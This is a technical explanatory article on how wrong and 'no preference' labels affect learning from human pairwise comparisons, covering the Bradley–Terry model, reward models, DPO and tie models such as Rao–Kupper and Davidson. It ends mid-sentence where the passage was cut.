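# Noisy preference labels: how wrong and "no preference" answers affect learning from human comparisons

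## Learning from pairwise comparisons

A preference label records one person's comparison of two outputs. Developers collect these labels to train language models and other systems because people often find it easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one or score an answer numerically. A learning algorithm then adjusts the model towards what people chose. Some labels are wrong, and some record no preference. The way the algorithm turns labels into changes in the model determines how much harm the wrong labels do and how useful the "no preference" labels are.

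*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on training language models, gives two possible answers to the question "How can I improve my sleep quality?" The first is a single sentence that recommends a regular bedtime, no late caffeine, and a quiet, dark bedroom. The second is a small plan with headings that covers things to do tonight and daily habits, and advises seeing a clinician if the trouble persists. Someone reading on a phone at two in the morning may prefer the first answer, while someone who has slept badly for months may prefer the second. Another reader may have no preference because both answers give much the same advice.

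These replies are written as '>' (the first output is better), '<' (the second is better) and '=' (neither is better). '>' and '<' are directional labels because they indicate a winner, while '=' is a no-preference label, or tie. Some labelling interfaces offer only '>' and '<', a forced choice in which a reader with no preference still has to pick a winner.

### The Bradley–Terry model

Most methods for learning from directional labels start from a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. The Bradley–Terry model gives every output a score $r$ and makes the chance of preferring output $i$ to output $j$ a logistic function of the difference between their scores:

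$$P(i \succ j) = \sigma(d) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d}}, \qquad d = r_i - r_j$$

Suppose the one-sentence answer about sleep has a score of 2 and the plan a score of 1. The difference $d$ is 1, $e^{-1}$ is about 0.37, and the probability of '>' is 1 / 1.37, or about 73%. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same probability, because only the difference matters. A difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 2 gives 88%, and a difference of 5 gives 99.3%. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins. The paper describes training simulated robots and Atari-playing agents from human comparisons of short video clips.

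The plain formula splits all the probability between '>' and '<', so using '=' answers requires either extending the model or converting them by some convention.

### What one label does to a reward model

For chess players a table of scores would do. A language model can produce a practically unlimited number of answers, so developers train a second network, the reward model, to compute a score from the text. It is usually itself a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number. For a prompt $x$, a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$, the standard training loss is

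$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big)$$

This is the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the label the person chose. If the short answer about sleep scores 1 higher than the plan and the person prefers the short answer, the loss is $-\log 0.73$, about 0.31. If the person prefers the plan, the loss is about 1.31.

Training reduces this loss by gradient descent. The margin $m$ is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's. The slope of the loss with respect to $m$ is $-\sigma(-m)$, so a single label pushes the chosen score up and the rejected score down, each with strength $\sigma(-m)$. The more the model already favors the chosen answer, the weaker the push.

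| Lead of one answer before the label arrives | Push from a label that favours the leader | Push from a label that favours the other answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.98 |

The strong push from a label that contradicts the model is useful when the model has the order wrong, but harmful when the label is wrong. On a pair where the model scores the better answer $m$ higher, a reversal (an error that turns '>' into '<' or '<' into '>') pushes $e^m$ times as hard as a correct label. At a lead of 2, it takes more than seven correct labels to cancel one reversal.

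If people choose the first answer in a share $q$ of comparisons, the pushes in the two directions balance, and the scores stop moving, when $\sigma(r_1 - r_2) = q$. If 73 of 100 votes favour the first answer, its score settles about 1 above the second's, provided the network is flexible enough to fit the pair. If all 100 votes favour it, training keeps widening the gap indefinitely.

### Direct preference optimization

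A reward model scores answers but does not write them. In the older procedure, the developer next uses reinforcement learning to adjust the language model to produce answers with high scores. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method, DPO, that trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

Their derivation begins with the aim of the reinforcement-learning step: obtain a high reward while staying close to a reference model $\pi_{ref}$, normally the language model as it stood before preference training. A coefficient $\beta$ sets the price of moving away. For this aim the best possible model has a known form,

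$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{ref}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives $r = \beta \log(\pi / \pi_{ref}) + \beta \log Z(x)$. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ cheaply, since it sums over every possible answer. But it depends only on the prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, so it cancels. What remains is a loss that contains nothing except probabilities the language model can supply:

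$$L_{DPO} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

This is the reward-model loss with $\beta \log(\pi / \pi_{ref})$ in place of the score, so each label has much the same effect as before. The label's gradient raises the log-probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with weight $\beta\sigma(-m)$, where $m$ is now the margin between these implicit scores. If training starts from the reference model, all margins are zero and right and wrong labels have equal weight at first. As margins grow, the weights begin to follow the pattern in the table. Rafailov and colleagues tried a version without the weight and found that it could make the language model degenerate.

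Because the loss depends only on the gap between the two answers, DPO can reduce the probability of both, as long as it reduces the rejected one further. Lambert reports that this often happens. The standard loss also doesn't account for how strong the preference was, and a near toss-up enters the dataset in the same form as an obvious win. Lambert puts DPO's results slightly behind those of reinforcement learning, but developers still use it widely because it is simple and takes little compute.

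### Choices that look wrong and labels that are wrong

In the sleep example, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that 27 people in 100 will choose the lower-scoring answer. They can do so without misreading anything, because people want different things and one person may waver between two close answers. The model treats this variation as part of the preference, and as the balance of pushes showed, the gap between the scores could not be estimated without it.

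This built-in randomness can be large. *Bridging Exploration and Persona* (Mao, Lu and colleagues, October 2026) tested a system that learns which persona (a description of style and behaviour placed in the prompt) suits a user. In one set of experiments, a simulated user compared two answers by their ROUGE-L scores, which measure overlap with a reference text, and drew each label from the Bradley–Terry formula. ROUGE-L runs from 0 to 1, so the scores differ by at most 1 and the better answer wins at most 73% of the time. When the scores differ by 0.1, it wins 52.5% of the time. After ten comparisons per query, the system still had the highest average score, 0.92 against 0.85 for the runner-up, on a scale where 1 is the best result of any compared method on each query. Labels this random evidently still carry information, at least when the randomness has exactly the form the learner assumes.

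A recording error comes afterwards. The person prefers the first answer and clicks on the second, or loses track of which was which. Such errors need not become rarer as the difference in quality grows, whereas Bradley–Terry randomness fades to almost nothing. Christiano and colleagues gave this as their reason for changing the formula. They assumed a 10% chance that the person answers uniformly at random, which turns the probability of '>' into

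$$P = 0.9\,\sigma(r_1 - r_2) + 0.05$$

With two possible answers, half of the random ones match the intended label by chance, so a 10% rate of random answers gives a noise rate (the probability that an error replaces a label with a different one) of 5%. The better clip therefore wins at most 95% of the time, however large the gap between the two.

Suppose people do err at this rate and the learner uses the plain formula. For a true difference of 1, the share of '>' labels falls from 73% to 71%, and the learner infers a difference of 0.89. For a true difference of 5, the share falls from 99.3% to 94.4%, and the inferred difference is only 2.8. The distortion is largest for the pairs that should be easiest to judge. More labels of the same kind will not remove it, because the estimate will converge on the wrong value. One pair's labels alone cannot reveal whether errors occurred, because 71%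 fits a difference of 0.89 without errors as well as a difference of 1 with them. The sign of recording error is a minority of reversed labels that persists on pairs where other evidence makes the winner obvious.

The benchmark *B-Pref* (2021) separates random choice from label flipping in its simulated teacher. The teacher first draws a preference from a random-choice model, which can be set anywhere from pure chance to perfect consistency. It can then flip the resulting label with a fixed probability.

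### Fixed datasets and live updates

In offline training, the labels are collected before training begins. The usual DPO procedure samples pairs of answers, collects labels on them and trains on the resulting fixed dataset. Often the dataset is a public one that somebody else made. Developers can inspect the labels before training, get a second opinion or throw out a bad batch. Lambert describes commercial labelling contracts in which data arrive weekly over perhaps six weeks, and buyers discard more of the early deliveries than of the later ones. Any reversed label that remains is one term in an average over the whole dataset.

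Test-time adaptation means updating a deployed model on the data it meets in use. An early method, *Tent* (2020), needed no labels. It adjusted a model during testing to lower the entropy of its predictions, making them less spread out over the possible answers. *Multi-Source Test-Time Adaptation as Dueling Bandits for Extractive Question Answering* (Ye, Xie and Ng, 2023) instead used simulated user comparisons. Questions arrive in small batches, and the labels on each batch update the models before they answer the next. Nobody reviews a label before it takes effect. Later labels may undo the damage from a wrong one, but by then users have already received answers from the altered model.

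*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) classifies training by when the improvement arrives, not by where the labels come from. If a company logs its users' choices and uses them in next month's fine-tuning run, the survey classes this as offline training because the system in use has not adapted. Some arrangements are mixed. Christiano and colleagues' raters compared clips while the robot was still learning, and the reward model kept training on the growing database of their labels. Online versions of DPO sample new answers from the current model and collect new labels for them. In Mao and colleagues' system, each comparison immediately changes the estimate of which persona is best, while the language model's weights stay fixed.

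### Dueling bandits

A deployed service may have several candidate models and not know which will serve its users best. Choosing among them by comparing two at a time is a dueling-bandit problem, a variant of the multi-armed bandit problem. *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul, 2018) surveys the standard form, in which there are $K$ options and an unknown probability $q_{i,j}$ that option $i$ beats option $j$. In each round the learner picks two options and observes a winner. It has to divide its rounds between options that have won so far and options it has hardly tried. Its performance is commonly measured by regret. The regret of a round is the average of the best option's probabilities of beating each of the two options picked, minus one half, and the learner tries to keep the total over all rounds small. Close contests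 take more comparisons to settle. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, about 35 comparisons are enough to show with 95% confidence that a model with an observed win rate of 73% is the better of two, while an observed win rate of 52.5% requires about 2,950.

In the standard problem, the options stay fixed while the learner compares them. In Ye and colleagues' version, the options are question-answering models that change during the comparisons. Each model is trained on a different kind of text, and when a user prefers one model's answer, both models in the pair train on that answer. The label also updates the running tally that the system uses to choose the next pair. A wrong directional label therefore gives both models a false training example and adds a false result to the tally.

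## What a "no preference" answer can mean

A "no preference" answer doesn't identify a winner for the learner to train on, so a developer has to decide what to do with it. The sensible decision depends on why the person gave that answer.

Suppose someone asks two models for the capital of Australia. If both reply "Canberra", the person answers '=', but they may well do the same if both reply "Sydney". In either case, the learner can conclude that the two scores are about equal. It can leave the "Canberra" replies alone, but it should make both "Sydney" replies less likely, which it can't learn from comparing them with each other. Food researchers face the same problem, because a taster can dislike both samples. In *Consumer Perceptions and Acceptability of Traditional Dishes Prepared with Provitamin A-Biofortified Maize*, tasters chose between white-maize and yellow-maize dishes and also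 rated the dishes on a five-point scale of faces. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) describes BigCodeArena, a platform where people compare programs written by language models and which has separate "Tie" and "Both Bad" votes.

A '=' can also mean that the difference was too small to notice. If a ten-sentence answer is cut one sentence at a time, a reader may answer '=' for every neighbouring pair of versions and still clearly prefer ten sentences to one. A learner that treated each '=' as exact equality would give all ten versions the same score. The '=' answers show only that each one-sentence difference is too small for this reader to notice.

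People may answer "no preference" even when two options differ a lot. A speaker with two drafts of a wedding toast, one funny and one moving, might be unable to rank them. If the drafts were equally good, fixing a clumsy line in the funny one should make the speaker prefer it. If the speaker still can't choose, they probably find the toasts incomparable, and then giving each toast a single score can't fit their answers. The learner would do better to find out who the audience is, or to keep both kinds of toast available.

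An annotator who is paid per comparison may also click '=' on two long proofs after three seconds, without comparing them. The learner should conclude nothing about the proofs from this answer, but the recorded label looks the same as a considered '='. Response times may reveal such answers, as may a few test pairs with an obvious winner.

### Forced choice

Under forced choice, all these people have to pick a winner. ASTM's *E2263 12*, a standard for paired preference tests, requires the assessor to choose a sample even if the selection is random.

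Suppose 100 people compare the short answer about sleep with the plan: 36 prefer the short answer, 24 prefer the plan and 40 have no preference. If the 40 split evenly, there are 56 votes for the short answer and 44 for the plan. Nearly half of the plan's votes come from people with no preference. The Bradley–Terry score difference is 0.41 for the 60 people with a preference and falls to 0.24 when the other 40 are included.

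An uneven split distorts the result more. If all 40 click on whichever answer comes first, the short answer wins with 76 votes when it is always shown first and loses with 36 when it is always shown second. Showing the answers in random order brings the average back to 56, but it doesn't correct for other habits, such as choosing the longer answer when in doubt.

If guesses split evenly between two replies, the right answer still gets the most votes when enough people vote on that pair. Few datasets have that many votes per pair. Lee counted how often questions recurred for the same two models in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous language models and vote on the replies. More than 99.9% of the questions occurred only once per pair of models. If the voter guessed on such a question, that guess is the only label the pair of replies has in training.

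Forced choice can still be useful, because people who believe they are guessing may lean slightly towards the better output, and a "=" would hide that lean. Researchers who study perception use such guesses. *Perceptual quality comparison between single-layer and scalable videos* (2012) asked viewers which of two versions of a video looked better, both with and without a "tie" option. When viewers had to choose, the study applied a 75% criterion from tests of just-noticeable differences. If half the viewers see the difference and pick the better video, and the other half guess, then on average 75% of all viewers pick it.

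That calculation assumes that everyone who sees the difference agrees on which video is better, but people who compare answers often disagree. A 75% vote for the short answer could come from 50 people who prefer it and 50 who guess, or from 75 who prefer it and 25 who prefer the plan.

### What forced-choice labels leave open

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, worked out exactly how much this kind of data leaves undetermined. Imagine three groups of 100 people who compare the two sleep answers:

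- In the split group, 60 people always prefer the short answer and 40 always prefer the plan.
- In the indifferent group, 20 people always prefer the short answer and 80 have no preference. Under forced choice, the 80 toss a fair coin.
- In the wavering group, everyone is alike, and each person prefers the short answer on 60% of occasions and the plan on 40%.

| Group | Forced choice: '>' / '<' | With '=' allowed: '>' / '=' / '<' | People who contradict themselves when asked twice under forced choice |
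|---|---|---|---|
| Split | 60 / 40 | 60 / 0 / 40 | 0% |
| Indifferent | 60 / 40 | 20 / 80 / 0 | 40% |
| Wavering | 60 / 40 | 60 / 0 / 40 | 48% |

The three groups produce identical anonymous forced-choice labels, so collecting more of these labels would not help tell the groups apart. Yet a developer should treat the groups differently. The split group needs a system that learns which users want which answer. Most people in the indifferent group would accept either answer. For the wavering group, the developer can average out the randomness and train on the majority view.

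To state the result in general, count '>' as +1, '=' as 0 and '<' as −1, and let $m$ be one person's average answer to a question over many occasions. Three quantities then describe the question:

- $\mu$, the average of $m$ over all people. This is the directional signal, the share of '>' labels minus the share of '<' labels.
- $\alpha$, the share of answers that would be '=' if people could give that answer.
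- $\tau$, the variance of $m$ from person to person, which measures persistent disagreement.

If people with no preference toss a fair coin, the probability of a '>' label is

$$P(>) = \frac{1 + \mu}{2}$$

Neither $\alpha$ nor $\tau$ appears in the formula. Saravanan and colleagues proved that the labels fix $\mu$ and are compatible with every combination of the other two that satisfies

$$0 \le \alpha \le 1 - |\mu|, \qquad 0 \le \tau \le 1 - \alpha - \mu^2$$

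A 60–40 vote gives $\mu = 0.2$, so the hidden share of '=' answers could be anywhere from 0% to 80%. The split group has $\alpha = 0$ and $\tau = 0.96$, the indifferent group has $\alpha = 0.8$ and $\tau = 0.16$, and the wavering group has $\alpha = 0$ and $\tau = 0$.

Letting people answer '=' measures $\alpha$ directly. This identifies the indifferent group but doesn't distinguish the split group from the wavering group. Asking the same person the same question twice measures $\tau$. Under forced choice, two different people disagree 48% of the time in all three groups. That rate minus the rate at which people contradict themselves is $\tau/2$, which is 48 percentage points for the split group, 8 for the indifferent group and 0 for the wavering group.

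Repeats happen to separate all three groups here, but they cannot replace the '=' option. If every person had no preference on 80% of occasions and preferred the short answer on the other 20%, their forced answers would match the wavering group's, even across repeats.

Saravanan and colleagues simulated a system that had to choose between averaging out the disagreement, personalizing, and asking for more information. For each question, it had 512 forced-choice labels, between 2 and 64 repeated pairs, and the same number of answers where '=' was allowed. With forced-choice labels alone, the system did about as well as guessing. It recovered all three decisions reliably only when it had both the repeats and the '=' answers. The simulated annotators were built to obey the theory's assumptions, so the experiment tests the mathematics but not how people behave.

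Some of those assumptions are hard to meet. One person's two answers must be independent, but people may remember their first answer. If the 80 indifferent people guess at random the first time and then repeat that guess, they never contradict themselves, so they look like a group with opposing preferences. The guesses must also favour neither answer. If they lean towards one, the labels give $\mu + c\alpha$ instead of $\mu$, where $c$ measures the lean from −1 to 1. Then even the average direction is uncertain, as in the earlier example where the short answer's vote ranged from 36 to 76.

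Measuring one question precisely also takes many answers. The paper's error bounds show that 185 answers with '=' allowed are enough to estimate $\alpha$ to within 0.1 with 95% confidence. The same guarantee for $\tau$ takes about 3,500 repeated pairs and 14,000 single labels. These bounds are conservative, but a developer with one label per question would still have to pool answers across many questions.

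The '=' option also doesn't show why someone chose it. Saravanan and colleagues proved that when one button covers both ties and incomparable pairs, the data determine only their combined share. Separate buttons would give the share of each.

### How people use the option

All of this assumes that people answer '=' when they have no preference. Sensory scientists test that assumption by serving the same product twice. Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2003), in *Consumers Report Preferences When They Should Not*, studied over 2,000 consumers this way to learn what answers to expect when the samples are identical. By the time of *Paired preference data with a no-preference option*, by Christensen, Ennis and colleagues, it was well established that a sizable proportion of people state a preference between identical samples even when they can answer "no preference", and that the proportion varies with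 the type of product.

The sensory-software company Compusense compared several such tests, one of which paired a product with itself. Compusense's *Investigating preference and discrimination via tetradic preference testing* (2015) notes that relatively few consumers choose "no preference" even when the two products are identical. In every type of test on Compusense's poster (2018), fewer than 30% of people chose "no preference". Even people whose answers were consistent within one test often changed their preference in another.

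One explanation is that asking people which of two samples they prefer may lead them to assume that the samples differ. *Paired preference tests using placebo pairs and different response options* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2008) measured this effect with identical pairs of potato chips, orange juices and cookies. *Confirmation of odd sample bias in triadic design preference tests* (Yoon, Kim and Lee, 2020) calls the result "preference bias" and points out that it makes preferences look more common than they are.

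If annotators of language-model answers behaved like these tasters, an '=' button would identify only some of the people who have no preference. If 30% of the 80 indifferent people in the earlier example used it, there would be 24 '=' labels, and the other 56 people would each give a false preference, a directional label where the true answer is '='. The observed share of '=' would then be less than a third of the true share. Careless annotators who click '=' to save time would raise the observed share.

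Identical pairs can help to correct for this. A researcher can compare the answers on the pair of interest with those on the identical pair, instead of expecting everyone without a preference to say so. *Paired Preference Tests* (Sung, Lee and colleagues, 2011) describes a harsher method, which uses identical pairs to find and remove people who avoid the "no preference" option. Both methods are harder to use with text, because readers can see that the two answers are identical. Light rewording would hide the repetition, but some readers might then have a real preference between the wordings.

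A "no preference" button is worth keeping even if people use it imperfectly. *Subjective Image Quality Assessment with Boosted Triplet Comparisons* (2021) gave its crowd workers a "not sure" option because earlier tests of image compression had found that it reduced stress and fatigue. It also cites audiology research that concluded forcing a choice might make paired comparisons less efficient.

### Ties in Chatbot Arena

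Lee measured how often people voted for a tie when comparing language-model answers on Chatbot Arena, using pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes, meaning votes for one model over the other. The median tie rate was 11.4%, and a tenth of the pairs had rates above 22.9%. Lee defined a pair's margin as the distance between one model's share of decisive votes and 50%. Among pairs with a margin of at most 0.10, the median tie rate was 21.1%. Across all the pairs, the correlation between tie rate and margin was −0.575, so more lopsided pairs tended to have fewer ties. The evidence is thin, however, because only 34 pairs in Lee's main analysis had enough votes, and only six of those had a margin of at most 0.10.

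Lee also compared three ways of counting ties. Suppose that out of 100 votes, model A wins 48, model B wins 32 and 20 are ties. Dropping the ties gives A 60% of the remaining votes, and counting each tie as half a vote for each model gives A 58%. The pessimistic count treats every tie as a loss for the model listed first. If that is A, then A gets 48% and B gets 52%.

| Treatment of ties | A's share in the example | Margin at Lee's 10th percentile | Votes needed to detect it, according to Lee |
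|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 60% | 0.133 | 186 |
| Half a vote each | 58% | 0.105 | 300 |
| Loss for the first model | 48% | 0.093 | 385 |

The vote counts are for a 90% chance of detecting the difference. They are rough, because the 10th-percentile margin with ties dropped is 0.082 in Lee's main analysis, and Lee's own formula gives about 149 votes for a margin of 0.133.

The rise from 186 to 300 also overstates how many more votes half-votes require, because the count of 186 leaves out ties. In the example, Lee's formula gives 263 decisive votes, or about 330 votes in all when a fifth are ties. For half-votes the formula gives 411, because it treats every vote as a full win or loss. Half-votes vary less, and allowing for that lowers the figure to about 330 as well. Unlike half-votes, the pessimistic count can change the winner. It also isn't always pessimistic, because it widens the margin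 when the first model is the weaker one.

*Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found more ties in Arena data, and a weaker link between ties and how closely matched the models were. Ties made up 30–40% of votes in its three datasets. In the largest, with 106,000 votes on 55 models, the gap between two models' ratings barely predicted ties. Ties were slightly rarer only in the tenth of votes with the widest gaps, at 0.89 to 0.96 times the usual rate. The questions mattered more than the gap in ratings. Tang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate 3,000 questions for difficulty and subjectivity. Ties were 37% more likely on the easiest questions and 35% more likely on the most objective ones, where two models will often give the same correct answer.

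Rating systems normally treat a tie as evidence that two models are equally good and move their ratings closer together. When Tang and colleagues had the systems ignore ties when updating ratings, the systems' predictions of later votes, ties included, improved by 0.5% to 3% on average, depending on the system. Leaving out the same number of votes at random made almost no difference. Many ties thus seem to reflect an easy question more than equal ability.

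The similarity of the answers also matters. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.8 million Arena votes and found ties in 44% of votes between versions of the same model, 43% between different sizes of a model and 35% between unrelated models. Related models are often close in quality, but they mostly tied more often than unrelated models with equally close scores. Pairs of models with more similar wording also tied more often. Lee had only a handful of close pairs, so these larger datasets deserve more weight. On their evidence, a small difference in rating is a poor substitute for asking whether a voter saw a difference between two particular answers.

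When voters did name a winner between two versions of one model, the result was more lopsided than the models' scores predicted. Bakshi and colleagues express this as a factor that multiplies the Bradley–Terry score difference and equals 1 for unrelated models. For versions of one model, the factor was 1.37 when they dropped ties, 1.43 when they included only plain ties, and 1.21 when they included every kind of tie.

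## How "no preference" answers enter training

Developers usually discard a pair with a "no preference" answer, count it as half a preference for each output, or use a model that gives ties their own probability. The same votes can produce different scores under each method.

### Discarding the pair

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, describe discarding tied pairs as common practice. A discarded pair causes no update to the model. Meta's developers dropped pairs with similar answers before training Llama 3 with DPO. Alibaba's developers sampled several answers for Qwen2 and paired only the ones that their reward model scored highest and lowest. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, report that Llama 3's annotators could choose among four grades, from "significantly better" to "marginally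 better", and that training used only pairs with the top two grades.

If the developer discards comparisons marked '=', the learner loses only one label to a mistaken '='. But the developer has paid for the comparison, and the two answers in it may still be useful. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that pairs with a small quality margin can destabilize training with a preference loss. The same pairs still helped in supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to reproduce an answer instead of comparing two.

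### Half a label each way

The half-label treatment counts '=' as half a '>' and half a '<'. With $d$ as the difference between the two scores, the loss is

$$L_{=} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(d) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(-d)$$

The slope of the loss with respect to $d$ is $\sigma(d) - \tfrac{1}{2}$. If the first answer leads by 1, the label pushes that answer's score down and the other score up, each with strength 0.23. The strength is 0.48 at a lead of 4 and zero when the scores are equal, where the loss reaches its minimum of $\log 2$, about 0.69.

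If people with no preference choose by tossing a fair coin, forcing them to choose gives the learner the same scores in the long run as recording "no preference" as a half label. The half label removes the randomness of individual guesses, along with any bias toward one option when the guesses aren't fair.

A mistaken '=' does more harm here than it would if '=' labels were discarded. If the better answer leads by 2, it takes more than three correct labels to cancel one mistaken '=', and more than seven to cancel one reversed label.

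In DPO, the scores measure how far the language model has moved from the reference model, so $d = 0$ means that the ratio between the two answers' probabilities is the same as in the reference model, not that the answers are equally probable. If the reference model writes the one-sentence answer about sleep four times as often as the plan, a '=' label holds the ratio at four to one, though both probabilities can still rise or fall together. Every margin is 0 when training starts from the reference model, so a '=' label has no effect until directional labels have changed the ratio, and then it counteracts that change.

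### The Rao–Kupper and Davidson models

In 1967 the statisticians Rao and Kupper proposed that a judge declares a tie when the difference they perceive is smaller than some threshold $\alpha$. The perceived difference is the true one plus the same random variation as in the Bradley–Terry model. If $\lambda = e^r$ is the strength of an output and $\nu = e^\alpha$, the probabilities are

$$P(>) = \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i + \nu\lambda_j} = \sigma(d - \alpha), \qquad P(<) = \frac{\lambda_j}{\lambda_j + \nu\lambda_i} = \sigma(-d - \alpha)$$

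$$P(=) = \frac{(\nu^2 - 1)\,\lambda_i\lambda_j}{(\lambda_i + \nu\lambda_j)(\lambda_j + \nu\lambda_i)}$$

The tie parameter $\nu$ controls how readily people answer '='. At $\nu = 1$ the threshold is zero, so ties never occur and the model reduces to Bradley–Terry. Two equally good outputs tie with probability $(\nu - 1)/(\nu + 1)$, which is a third at $\nu = 2$ and a half at $\nu = 3$.

If the score difference is 0.5 and $\nu = 2$, then $e^{0.5}$ is about 1.649 and the probability of '>' is 1.649 / 3.649, or 0.452. The probability of '<' is 1 / (1 + 2 × 1.649), or 0.233, and the probability of '=' is the remaining 0.315.

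Davidson's model, from 1970, makes the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities:

$$P(>) = \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i + \lambda_j + 2\nu\sqrt{\lambda_i\lambda_j}}, \qquad P(=) = \frac{2\nu\sqrt{\lambda_i\lambda_j}}{\lambda_i + \lambda_j + 2\nu\sqrt{\lambda_i\lambda_j}}$$

The Davidson model's $\nu$ is on a different scale from the Rao–Kupper model's. In the Davidson model, ties never occur when $\nu = 0$, and equally good outputs tie with probability $\nu/(1 + \nu)$. For such pairs, a Davidson $\nu$ of 0.5 gives the same tie probability as a Rao–Kupper $\nu$ of 2.

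| Model, for a score difference of 0.5 | '>' | '<' | '=' | '>' divided by '<' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 0.622 | 0.378 | none | 1.65 |
| Rao–Kupper, ν = 2 | 0.452 | 0.233 | 0.315 | 1.94 |
| Davidson, ν = 0.5 | 0.419 | 0.254 | 0.326 | 1.65 |

The last column shows how the models differ on Luce's choice axiom. For paired comparisons, the axiom requires the ratio of '>' to '<' to equal the ratio of the two strengths, which here is $e^{0.5}$, or about 1.65. Davidson built his model to satisfy the axiom. The Rao–Kupper model violates it because its threshold turns a larger share of the weaker output's wins into ties than of the stronger output's.

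Discarding ties distorts the scores under only one of these models. If people behave as Davidson assumed, a learner that drops every '=' and fits the Bradley–Terry model to the rest still recovers the true difference of 0.5. If they behave as Rao and Kupper assumed, it estimates 0.66, because dropping the ties makes people look more decided than they are. Half labels underestimate the difference under both models, giving 0.45 for the Rao–Kupper votes and 0.33 for the Davidson votes.

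Votes on a single pair can't determine which model is right. In the earlier vote on the sleep answers, 36 people preferred the short answer, 24 preferred the plan, and 40 had no preference. Both models reproduce those shares exactly, Rao–Kupper with a difference of 0.29 and $\nu$ of about 2.4, and Davidson with a difference of 0.41 and $\nu$ of about 0.68. To choose between them, a researcher would need '=' answers on many pairs with different gaps in quality.

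During training, both models make a '=' label pull the scores together, as the half label does.

| Lead of one answer before the '=' arrives | Half label | Rao–Kupper, ν = 2 | Davidson, ν = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.72 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 0.48 | 0.96 | 0.43 |

The Rao–Kupper pull is the strongest because its tie probability is proportional to the product of the two answers' win probabilities, so one tie counts in the loss as two full labels, one for each answer. As $\nu$ falls towards 0, Davidson's pull approaches that of the half label.

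The tie parameter also changes how strongly a directional label pushes the scores. When the scores are equal, a '>' label has a push of 0.50 under the Bradley–Terry model and 0.67 under Rao–Kupper with $\nu = 2$. This is reasonable because someone who picks a winner when they could have answered '=' gives stronger evidence than someone who had to choose.

### Tie models in DPO and reward learning

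Two papers applied these formulas to language-model training in autumn 2024, but neither used "no preference" answers from people. Chen and colleagues wrote that no substantial preference dataset with annotated ties existed at the time, and that annotation guidelines typically excluded ties.

Chen and colleagues replaced the Bradley–Terry model in DPO with each of the tie models and set $\nu$ so that equally good answers tie half the time. For Chinese–English translation, they sampled 32 translations of each sentence from a 7-billion-parameter model and scored them with BLEURT, an automatic measure of closeness to a reference translation. They paired the best translation with the worst as a clear preference, and the two with the closest scores as a tie. For summaries of Reddit posts, they trained a model with ordinary DPO and then labeled the pair with the smallest margin for each prompt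 as a tie. About 15% of the pairs became ties.

They then added the tied pairs to ordinary DPO training, with the slightly higher-scoring output as the winner. Performance generally fell. The tie models could absorb the same pairs without that loss. On the summaries, at one setting of $\beta$, a judge model compared each system's output with summaries written by people:

| Training, at β = 0.3 | Win rate against human summaries |
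|---|---|
| DPO, clear pairs only | 63.7% |
| DPO, tied pairs added with a forced winner | 58.6% |
| DPO, tied pairs added with the winner reversed | 60.9% |
| Rao–Kupper version, with ties | 68.0% |
| Davidson version, with ties | 68.8% |

Reversing the winners on the tied pairs made little difference, which suggests that those summaries really were close. The advantage of the tie models is less certain, because the test had 256 summaries and each win rate therefore has a margin of error of about six points. Ordinary DPO on clear pairs also reached 71.5% at its best setting of $\beta$, which equals the best Davidson run and exceeds the 68.0% of the best Rao–Kupper run.

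Ties had a clearer effect on how much the model's outputs changed from the reference model's, as measured by KL divergence. In translation, the Rao–Kupper version reached a BLEURT score of 67.1 at a KL divergence of about 12, while DPO on clear pairs reached the same score at about 29. A larger $\beta$ might have narrowed the gap, since DPO's score was still high at the largest value Chen and colleagues tried.

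In Chen and colleagues' tests on unseen pairs, the DPO model trained only on clear pairs gave tied translations margins that averaged close to 0 but had a standard deviation of 13. A margin of 13 means near-certainty that one translation is better, so the model gave near-certain preferences, in both directions, between translations of almost equal quality. With the Rao–Kupper version, the standard deviation fell to 1.3. When the Rao–Kupper formula was used to classify unseen pairs, the model trained without ties correctly identified 87% of clear pairs but only 33% of ties, while the version trained with ties identified 75% of clear pairs and 72% of ties. The conference version of the paper, by Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), also reports improvements over DPO in translation and mathematical reasoning.

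Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, concentrated on the error that forced choice introduces. They assumed that people follow the Rao–Kupper model but must pick a winner, and that they guess evenly when they have no preference. A Bradley–Terry learner then converges on

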